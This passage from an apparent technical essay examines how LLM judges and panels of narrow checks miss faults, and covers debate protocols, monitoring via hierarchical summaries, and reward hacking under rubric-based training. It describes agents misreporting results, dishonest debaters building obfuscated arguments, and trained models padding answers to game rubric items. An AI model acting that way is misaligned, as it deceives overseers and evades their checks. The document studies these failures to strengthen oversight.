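| The candidate | 77.8%, 55.5% | 56.5%, 16.0% | 55.0%, 12.5% |
| Nothing (holistic rubric) | 85.0%, 70.0% | 72.0%, 46.5% | 69.8%, 45.5% |
| Both | 90.0%, 80.0% | 80.3%, 61.0% | 75.5%, 52.0% |
| The reference | 97.5%, 95.0% | 93.3%, 87.0% | 86.8%, 74.5% |

Across four judges (Zhang also ran Sonnet 4.6 on two of the designs), splitting the candidate was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the holistic rubric. When they split the candidate, two of the judges did little better than the 50 per cent they would have scored by calling every candidate supported. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the rubric and used 28 to 29 per cent more tokens.

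Reminding the judge about completeness didn't have the same effect as giving it a list. On a sample of 50 candidates, Opus 4.6 scored 78 per cent when it split the candidate, whether or not the prompt explicitly asked about completeness. Three versions of the holistic rubric scored 88 to 94 per cent on the same sample.

Splitting the candidate did better when the fault was a false statement. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, it was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric for all four judges, and up to 3.25 points more accurate.

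Zhang constructed the labels mechanically, so an ASQA answer with half the reference missing counted as incomplete even if the missing half hardly mattered. Zhang then labelled 60 candidates by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all ASQA answers that were correct but not exhaustive. One gave 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covered the amendment's passage. Under the new labels, splitting the candidate beat the holistic rubric for all three judges, by one or two answers out of 60, and splitting the reference came last. These labels are one person's opinion of a small sample, but they show that the ranking depends on whether the user needs everything in the reference. In another test, on model-written answers, the judge that split the reference accepted only 16 to 38 per cent of the full answers, though nobody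 had confirmed that they were complete.

A coverage check doesn't always need a single call that reads the whole work. If the replication's report is too long for one call, a program can check each part in a separate call and conclude that the third dataset is missing only if every call fails to find it. This rule errs in the work's favour, because one false find is enough to hide a real omission. If each of ten independent calls wrongly reports finding the dataset 3 per cent of the time, the program will overlook a real omission about 26 per cent of the time.

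People and models both tend to neglect these questions. Ought's judges overlooked missing evidence, and Opus deleted a useful coverage check while revising a rubric. A designer has to write coverage checks deliberately and protect them from revision.

### True statements in a misleading order

If training had finished in the replication, the agent might have reported that it decided to count any accuracy within a point of the paper's as a success, then ran the evaluation and got a result within that margin. Suppose the log shows that it ran the evaluation first and chose the margin after seeing the result. All three claims would still pass their separate checks, because the agent did choose that margin, run that evaluation and get that result. Only the order is false, but it makes a margin chosen to fit the result look like one set in advance.

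*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from this kind of deception. The test starts with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed each summary's events in chronological order, a program shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary in the shuffled order. In one example, a man is violent towards his partner, they break up, and she later goes out with someone else. In the shuffled version, her going out seems to provoke the violence.

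The judges scored how well true and shuffled summaries matched the original text. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, had an AUC of 50.45 out of 100. The same model had an AUC of 64.23 when it read each summary whole.

FActScore did no better than chance because its score doesn't depend on the order of the claims. The score $f(y)$ of a summary $y$ is the share of its claims that the source supports. A shuffled summary $y'$ contains the same claims, and the verdict on each depends only on the claim and the source, so $f(y') = f(y)$. The true summaries and their shuffled versions therefore have identical lists of scores. If we draw one score at random from each list, the true summary is as likely to score lower as higher, so with ties counted as half, the AUC is exactly 50. The extra 0.45 presumably comes from small differences in how the model split and judged the two versions.

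The proof covers every aggregation rule that uses only the claims and their verdicts, including all-must-pass and weighted averages. A better model wouldn't help, because perfectly accurate verdicts would still be the same for both versions. But the proof no longer applies if a call gets the whole text, or if a claim states its own place in the order, as in "the agent chose the margin before it ran the evaluation". A panel that splits only the questions, and gives each call the whole text, can therefore check the order. For the replication, one question could be whether the log shows the agent choosing its margin before the first evaluation.

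Zheng, Lapata and Pan's repair, DoveScore, adds a check of this kind. A model separates the claims into events and descriptions and checks each against the source. It then arranges the correct events twice, once as they happen in the source and once as they happen according to the summary. The order score $S_O$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs that the two arrangements put in opposite orders. With $S_E$ and $S_D$ as the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, and $\alpha$ as the share of claims that are events, the result is

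$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

If a summary has four events and two descriptions, all of them correct, but puts two of the six event pairs in the wrong order, FActScore would give it 1. DoveScore gives it (4/6 × 1 × 4/6) + (2/6 × 1), or 0.78.

DoveScore reached an AUC of 65.25, about 15 points above FActScore but only one point above the same model reading the summary whole. On the hardest cases, where the shuffle had reversed only 5 to 15 per cent of the event pairs, both scored about 58. Reading the whole summary didn't solve the problem either. With an AUC of 64, the model gave the true summary the higher score in fewer than two out of three comparisons.

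These scores come from GPT-4o mini, and the other models in the test had at most 70 billion parameters. Current models are probably better at noticing a false order when they read a whole text and at sorting events for a method like DoveScore.

### Contradictions between distant parts

The original replication reports 30 epochs of training, but its log stops after ten. A check that gets both the report and the log can find this contradiction, and a designer can easily anticipate it. Other contradictions are harder to foresee. Suppose the report gives the training time as two hours, the settings file specifies 30 epochs, and the log shows that each epoch took 12 minutes. Any two of these facts are compatible, but all three can't be true because 30 epochs of 12 minutes would take six hours.

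The panel can fix this by adding a check that multiplies the epochs by the time per epoch and compares the result with the reported training time. If nobody thinks of that question, the panel could look for contradictions by trying combinations of parts, but the number of tokens grows quickly. Cutting the replication's 100,000 tokens into 13 parts gives 78 pairs and 286 groups of three. Reading every pair takes about 1.2 million tokens, and reading every group of three takes about 6.6 million. Unless something such as a summary brings the parts together, it takes fewer tokens to have one call read the whole work and look for contradictions.

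Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested how well a judge can do without comparing parts of a log. In one log they discuss, an agent declares that a book is ready to be put in its place. That step looks fine by itself, but an earlier step records that the book wasn't there.

They compared two ways of finding the first faulty step in 163 logs of failed runs. A simple classifier, trained on other logs, saw only the words of one step at a time. GPT-4.1 had no special training but saw every step so far:

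| Source of the error | Number of logs | Classifier, one step | GPT-4.1, all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by researchers | 108 | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Made by the agent itself | 55 | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All | 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall tie combines opposite results for planted errors and errors that agents make themselves. A developer who tested only on planted errors would conclude that a judge can work from one step at a time, and would deploy one that misses four in five of the errors agents make themselves. Planted errors often leave traces in the wording. In a separate set of 311 logs with planted errors, a similar classifier found the faulty step every time, relying heavily on common words such as "already" and "so".

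The type of task may explain part of the difference, because all the coding failures had planted errors and most of the agents' own errors came from other kinds of work. Among the 68 failures outside coding, the classifier's advantage on planted errors shrank from 46 points to 12.5. With so few logs, even that gap may be due to chance.

A developer who tests a panel with planted errors should therefore include some that can be found only by comparing parts of the work. In the replication, the developer could change the learning rate in the settings file to another plausible value and leave the report unchanged.

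### Small defects that add up

Suppose the paper claims that a new training method beats an older one by 0.7 points, averaged over 12 datasets. The panel checks each reported accuracy against the log and accepts any figure within one point. On every dataset, the agent reports the new method 0.4 points too high and the older method 0.4 points too low. All 24 checks pass, and each verdict is correct under the rule, but the errors shift the difference between the methods by 0.8 points in the new method's favor. If the older method was ahead by 0.1 points in the replication, the report shows the new method ahead by 0.7 and wrongly appears to confirm the paper's claim.

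A yes/no verdict discards the size and direction of an error, just as a list of claims can discard their order. Each check can preserve both by returning the reported figure minus the logged one, and a program can then average these differences for each method. No call needs access to the whole work. The program can also test whether the errors consistently favour one method. If honest errors are independent and equally likely to favour either method, all 24 will favour the new one in about one in 17 million replications.

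This works for quantities that a program can add. It is harder with a report that has a slightly vague method section, a slightly selective discussion and a slightly overstated title, because the checks don't return results in a common unit. One call could read all the minor faults together and judge their combined effect, provided the checks record minor faults even when they return "met".

### Finding the step that caused a failure

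Each step in an agent's log builds on earlier ones, so the fault a developer needs to fix may be far from the visible failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed runs by teams of AI agents. Experts marked the decisive error in each log, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

GPT-4o then tried to find that step. In one method it read the whole log and named the responsible agent and step. In another it went through the log from the beginning and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. This isn't a panel of isolated checks, because the judge reads the log cumulatively, but the judge has to decide without knowing what happens next. The table gives the results when the judge also knew the correct answer to the agents' task:

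| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log helped the judge decide which agent was responsible but made it worse at finding the exact step. On short logs, with at most ten steps, it did worse than guessing. On long logs, it more often came close, landing within five steps of the error 43 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the step-by-step method.

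Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined the methods, using the whole log to name an agent and then checking only that agent's steps. This found the right step in 12.3 per cent of long logs, compared with 7.9 per cent for the step-by-step method alone, a difference of only two or three logs out of 58. It used about 149,000 tokens per log, nearly nine times as many as reading the whole log once.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite ranking for steps in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which used logs of 220 failed runs that recorded what each agent received as well as what it produced. The method that read the whole log at once found the right step 28.1 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for the method that went step by step. They suggest that their longer logs overloaded the step-by-step method in its later calls. An agentic judge that chose which parts of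 the log to open reached 30.3 per cent, and 33.3 per cent when it could also rerun the system from a suspected step. Removing the agents' inputs from the log lowered the agentic judge's accuracy from 30 to 19 per cent, so including the inputs mattered far more than whether the judge explored the log or read it all at once.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods again with three models and five sets of logs. Going step by step did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. Two of the five sets came from Chen, Wang and colleagues' runs but left out the agents' inputs, which may partly explain the different result. Neither method is reliably better at finding the step where an agent went wrong.

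Newer models do much better at the task but still don't solve it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on part of the original 2025 collection. The models found the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of short logs and 25 to 39 per cent of long ones.

A judge that scores each step separately can blame a later step for trouble that an earlier one caused, a weakness Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call *downstream contamination*. In one log, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover look much worse than the click, so the judge will blame one of them. In the replication, the step where the agent typed 0.91 into the plotting script looks worst, but the trouble may have started when it launched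 training with too little memory.

Their method passes some of the blame back to earlier steps. If $S_i$ is the error score of step $i$, the new score is

$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma B_i$$

where $B_i$ is the average error score of the later steps, weighted by how much each one draws on step $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how much blame to pass back. The weights come from a language model's attention, a record of which earlier text it used while processing each step. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on short logs from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent. On another collection it made almost no difference, with 61.4 per cent before and 61.8 after. An aggregation rule can therefore recover some of what separate scores lose, if it knows how the steps depend on one another.

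Selecting evidence carefully can also help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes irrelevant parts of the log but keeps the context in which each agent was called, which preserves the connections between steps. This raised GPT-5's accuracy at finding the step at fault by 13.6 points over using the unfiltered log.

Some failures have no obviously faulty step because the agent never did something it should have done. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a judge identified the step more accurately when its prompt explained that the decisive step in an omission is the one where the agent gives up. Its accuracy rose to 85 per cent on one set of logs and 31 per cent on another. Much of the judge's error had come from an unclear question rather than an inability to read the log. Always choosing the last step was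 still more accurate on both sets, because agents usually give up there.

### Whether the work serves its purpose

Suppose someone ordered the replication to decide whether to use the new training method on their own data. The rubric requires the agent to run both methods, use the paper's learning rate and report both accuracies. The agent met every requirement, but it trained the new method for 30 epochs and the older one for five, so the person can't use the results to decide.

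A check on whether both methods trained for the same number of epochs would catch this fault. But an agent can spoil a comparison in many other ways, such as tuning only one method or choosing datasets that favor one, and no list will cover them all. A broader check could ask whether a reader could safely choose between the methods based on this work. This check would need the whole work and a statement of what the reader wants to decide, which the work may not contain. The statement matters because an answer that is complete for one reader can be only half an answer for another, as with the ratification date in Zhang's nine disputed answers.

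Fault also depends on each agent's purpose. Under Chen, Wang and colleagues' definition, if one agent invents a fact and another agent had the job of catching such errors, the decisive failure occurs at the step where the second agent misses it. A check given only the invented fact can correctly flag it as false, but it can't determine whether the system still had a chance to recover.

A judge that reads everything can still get such questions wrong. Wang and colleagues' judge for computer-use agents read each log in one call and came close to human accuracy on which subgoals the agent had completed. It did much worse on whether a subgoal was still possible, with an F1 score of 61.9 compared with 91.6 for a second human. It was too optimistic, and more reasoning widened the gap. Human annotators called subgoals impossible in 15.3 per cent of cases, while the judge did so in 9.7 per cent without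 reasoning and 5.1 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. A designer who adds one broad question about the whole work should therefore test it against human verdicts before letting it overrule the narrow checks.

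## Can something see the whole without becoming an agentic judge?

Many of the faults that a panel misses show up only when distant parts of the work are considered together. An agentic judge can connect those parts through its memory. A designer can instead have calls pass summaries upward, add a final call that reads everything, or add an opponent that points to the flaw. Each of these restores some of the memory or freedom of choice that the narrow design removes.

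### Summaries passed upward

In the best-known early use of recursive summaries, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole novels, a task too long for people to check. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. Raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it in the tree, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

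The whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes from every level accumulated at the top. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but their average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

Splitting the book caused some of the losses. In a mystery, a detail may become important only 200 pages later, and a call that summarises an early chapter has no basis for including it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's "hand". The chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only a short passage and reported a marriage proposal. A growing resentment may also be spread so thinly through a book that no chapter summary mentions it.

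The invented replication has the same problem. The earlier contradiction about training time depended on a line in the log showing that each epoch took 12 minutes. A call that summarises the log will probably drop that line, because its input doesn't include the report's claim of 30 epochs in two hours.

Wu and colleagues supply missing context by putting summaries of earlier passages into each new prompt, which restores memory in written form. The calls then have to run in order, and a mistake in an early summary can affect every later one.

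Anthropic later used a version in which the lower calls stay independent. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company looks for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. Scoring each request separately can't distinguish a click that is part of a software test from one made for a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A separate call condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. Another call reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't listed that harm.

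Anthropic's reviewers rated 96 per cent of the lower summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98 per cent complete enough. But they compared each summary with its own interaction, so these ratings don't measure how often a summary left out a detail that mattered only in combination with another interaction. The upper summaries cite examples, and before acting on one, a reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the citations include only what the summarising call selected as relevant.

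For the replication, the designer has to decide how much each of the 116 checks passes up:

| Each check passes up | Total | What the aggregator can notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Met" or "not met" | 116 words | Which requirements failed |
| The verdict, the deciding figure and its location, in 20 words | 2,320 words | Contradictions between the recorded figures |
| A paragraph of 200 words | 23,200 words | Any relation between findings that the paragraphs describe |

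If each check returns a one-word verdict, a fixed formula can combine the verdicts, but it can't account for how the findings relate. If each check returns a full paragraph, the aggregator has to be a model that reads almost a third as many words as the work itself contains. That makes it a new holistic judge, working from descriptions of the work instead of the work itself. The 20-word record is a reasonable compromise, but whoever writes it has to know beforehand which figures to record. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML keynote about condensing long agent runs for expert reviewers, lists the boundary between helping a reviewer and judging automatically as an open question.

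### A final call that reads everything

A fresh call can also read the whole work once and answer a broad question, such as whether any part of it contradicts another. This call carries over nothing from the checks, opens no files and has no later turn, so it has the holistic judge's view of the whole without the agency. For the replication, it adds 100,000 tokens to the 400,000 that a panel of four calls reads, or less than 1 per cent to the 11.6 million that 116 separate calls read.

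If the work is too long for one context, the final call can read the verdicts and their reasons instead, but then it has information only about what the checks covered. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), GPT-5 mini split questions into an average of about nine subtasks. People answered the subtasks on which the model was unsure, and a final call combined all the answers. This did not improve results on three datasets about detecting deception. When the question was whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation that included gardening advice, the model wrote subtasks about the gardening but none about the suspicious behaviour, so the final call had no answer about that behaviour to use.

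None of the studies discussed so far compares the same narrow checks on long work with and without a final call that reads all of it. Farzi and Dietz's work on search results and Dhuliawala and colleagues' work on checking drafts come close, but both use short texts. A designer who wants to know how much a final call adds on long work will have to measure it.

Missed faults and false flags both matter in that measurement. Suppose 200 replications pass every narrow check, and 20 of them have a fault that only a reader of the whole could find. If the final call catches 60 per cent of those faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound work, it will flag 12 faulty replications and 9 sound ones. That is useful if a person reviews the 21 flagged cases, but if a flag means automatic failure, 43 per cent of those failures will be mistakes.

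The final call, like the narrow checks, should probably not see other calls' verdicts. A program can then compare the final call's answer with the panel's and send disagreements to a person.

Because the call takes no actions, it can't fetch a results file that is missing from its prompt. The call could name the file it needs, and a program could fetch that file and run the call again, but this is the first turn of an agentic judge's loop. Allowing only one such request, from a fixed list of files, would leave the program with most of the control.

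### An opponent who points to the flaw

In *debate* (Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, 2018), two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who can't check all of it. Debate is a form of factored evaluation in which the debaters' dispute determines which small piece the judge examines. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value. The program's author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that calls a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. The judge then only has to look up how that version behaves.

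Repeated halving shows how much reading this can save. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 steps and one debater claims that all of them are right. That claim splits into two, one for each half of the calculation, and the critic chooses the half with the mistake. After one round 512 steps remain in dispute, after two rounds 256, and after ten rounds just one, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The judge checks only that step.

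The judge in a debate can be a stateless narrow check, but the debaters still have memory and agency. They read everything, choose what to claim and can plan several rounds ahead. A critic could deliberately leave a flaw unmentioned, just as a misaligned collector could leave a file unopened. Debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding the critic for winning.

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes several ways to cheat that they found in human trials of debate, and two of their fixes are relevant to narrow checks. A dishonest debater could make only true claims that together gave a false impression, so they let the opponent also dispute which answer was better given all the claims. Debaters could also say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning helped. To stop this, the rules saved a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent could question that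 copy. Evasion was harder because the copy had no memory of the later debate and couldn't fit its answers to it.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Halving works only if the critic knows which half contains the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know to be wrong, although neither can find the mistake. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

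Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but its factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. If the debate continues by halving the ranges, the honest debater has to guess every time. If the flaw is in one of 1,024 places, guessing finds it in about one debate in 1,024.

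Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is harder than testing for primes. Human debates about physics worried them more. For every physics question they studied, they could build an obfuscated argument by repeatedly adding a subclaim that would have about an even chance of being true if the main answer was wrong. Honest arguments could look similar. Two honest arguments already had about 30 claims each with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

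Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough that random search would find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct despite a few flaws. They also pointed out that with enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could write out their arguments in full and have a model check them throughout. A panel of narrow checks does this. Checking 1,024 written steps with 1,024 calls is practical, and nobody has to guess where to look. Obfuscation is therefore a threat mainly when the full argument is too long to write out, or when no single step reveals the flaw.

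### Putting probabilities on the parts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reply is to stop requiring the opponent to find the flaw. In *prover-estimator debate*, a prover splits a claim into subclaims, and an estimator states how likely they are to be true, separately and together. The prover then picks one subclaim to split further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. Apart from a factor that makes later rounds count more, the prover's reward in each round is

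$$a\,(v - p)$$

where $p$ is the estimator's probability for the claim in dispute, and $a$ is 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value $v$ is 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim follows from answers drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities for the new subclaims. In the last round, human judgement supplies $v$.

Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but also states that they can't all be true, so the main claim fails. Whichever subclaim the prover picks will be true nine times in ten, so the prover gains nothing on average by calling the estimator's probability too high or too low.

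An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some small $\rho$. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so $\rho$ is 4.

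By the same definition, an all-must-pass rule is very unstable. If a replication meets all 116 requirements, one wrong verdict changes the grade, so $\rho$ is 116. A long chain of steps that must all be right doesn't benefit either. Each halving of the chain has a $\rho$ of 2. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds, so ten rounds again need about 1,024 debates, the same as guessing. The method saves effort when an argument has many independent pieces of evidence and still holds without some of them.

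The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety, since a dishonest prover loses on average either way. The guarantee covers average rewards during training, not the verdict on any one piece of work. It also allows the estimator more computing power than the prover, and the gap grows steeply with the number of subclaims per round. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. It is still unknown how often real arguments are stable.

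### One critique for a weaker judge

A much simpler kind of debate already helps some judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge whether stronger models had solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer. In the comparison condition, the stronger model also argued for its answer. The debate condition added a critic that could agree or disagree.

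They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when its verdict was right:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
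| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, false passes fell by 7 to 10 points while false fails stayed about the same. The critic in those pairs was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. These differences may explain why only three pairs improved, but five pairs are too few to confirm it.

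Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference, and in the pairs that improved, 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts were the same with and without the rebuttals. This suggests that a panel could add just two fresh calls. One reads the whole work and writes a critique, and the other reads the work with that critique and gives a verdict. Only one message passes between them, so this adds back very little memory. Elasky and colleagues tested this only on tasks where a program can confirm the answer, and they didn't compare it with a panel of narrow checks.

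### Which tasks can be split?

All these structures still depend on a good split or on a reader who notices the right thing. In Xu and colleagues' tests, splitting helped when the parts could be answered independently. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search, 25 on questions about long passages and 18 on very hard academic questions. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from 30 questions or fewer, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

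In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues tried to keep the purpose of the task in view by having Gemini state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. Across 3,957 questions, the majority answer of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time without help and 64.5 per cent with the subtasks. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with the subtasks. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans, 84.9 per cent with the subtasks and 89.7 per cent without.

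The split may not have caused this result. Gemini filled in the subtasks it was confident about (96 per cent of them on one dataset), so people mostly reviewed its answers. The researchers also did not establish that they had assigned people to the two conditions at random. Still, the result supports hiding the panel's verdicts from a final call, which might otherwise adopt the panel's mistakes in the same way. Shi and colleagues say that which tasks can usefully be split, and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are, remain open questions.

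## What happens when a model is trained against the checks?

When a developer trains a model on a panel's verdicts, rather than only using them to grade finished work, each false pass makes the model more likely to take the same shortcut again.

### From verdicts to a reward

In mathematics and programming, a program can often compute the reward for reinforcement learning by checking the answer or running tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computed the reward from a rubric for open-ended questions in medicine and science.

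At each training step, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to a question. GPT-4o mini judged every answer against a list of about seven or eight items, which another model had written from a reference answer. The reward was the weighted share of items that the answer met, with weights from 0.3 for an optional item to 1 for an essential one. The training method, called GRPO, then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

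$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Models trained with the best version of the method scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench, and 7 per cent higher on a multiple-choice science test, than models trained on an overall score given without a rubric. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, which worked better than a weighted sum of separate verdicts on each item. The gains therefore support writing the items down, but not judging them separately.

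Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used something closer to a panel of narrow checks in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. A 72-billion-parameter model scored each checklist item separately from 0 to 100, and they averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. A program also checked items that were exact enough, such as whether a text contains a given word. The weighted average of the item scores determined which of two answers was better, and a smaller model learned to favour the better ones.

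Checklist training raised the smaller model's score on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 84.1. Training on the same judge's choices between answers, made without a checklist, lowered the score from 78.1 to 76.1. Checklist training was the only method tested that improved the model on all five benchmarks, although training with a conventional reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, did much better on one of them. The grading took about four days on eight high-end GPUs.

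### Why many items might be harder to exploit

A judge that gives one overall score has to decide what matters, so a model in training may be able to raise the score through length or style. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) contrasts this with a rubric reward, which a developer can read item by item to see what earned the points.

Checklist items can also direct a judge's attention to obvious faults. In one of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples, a judge scored translations of a greeting into Spanish. Without a checklist, it gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

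Dividing the requirements among separate calls may add some protection. Akinwande and colleagues found that it reduced false passes on work presented to get a favorable verdict, but not when the presentation swayed the verdict on each requirement separately.

### What no item asks for

The main argument against training on a checklist is that qualities missing from the list go unrewarded, so a model may sacrifice them to score higher on the listed items. Viswanathan and colleagues encountered this early, when their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added an item to every checklist to check whether the response addressed the request directly and stayed on topic. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, subtracts 0.6 from the reward if the model leaves out its reasoning, because the model could otherwise avoid breaking safety rules by writing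 none.

Adding items one at a time can't cover everything, because a rubric writer can list the facts that should appear in an answer but not every way it can be bloated, overconfident or subtly false. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified nearly 13,000 rubric items and found that 90 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 9 per cent depended on the answer being correct or avoiding something.

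The effect shows up when someone measures quality by other means. Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, graded a model every 20 steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used criteria written by physicians and kept out of training. All three trained models on medical questions:

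| Study | Measure close to the training reward | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | With the rubric, judges preferred the trained model on 86% of questions | Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78% |
| Yang and colleagues | The training judge's score rose to 72% | The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%, then averaged 28.2% late in training |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | The score on detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1 | The score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0 |

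In Yang and colleagues' run, the two judges' scores rose together at first, so the model was really improving. The stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 of 600 and then declined. On science questions it fell much further, from 67.5 per cent to about 46. The decline can also come very early. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a repeat of its training run in which the model's score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

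One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. To find out why such answers received high rewards, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

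Training on a checklist doesn't always have this result. In the same study, a model trained on writing tasks improved by 16 points on the independent measure, and judges without a rubric preferred it to the untrained model.

### An example with five items

Suppose a developer trains the agent in the invented replication on five equally weighted items. The training run must finish all 30 epochs, the reported accuracy must match the log, and the report must explain any gap between its result and the paper's. The report must also address variation between runs and the method's limitations, but the judge passes those two items if the report merely says "Results may vary between runs" and "The method has limitations".

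The agent makes four attempts:

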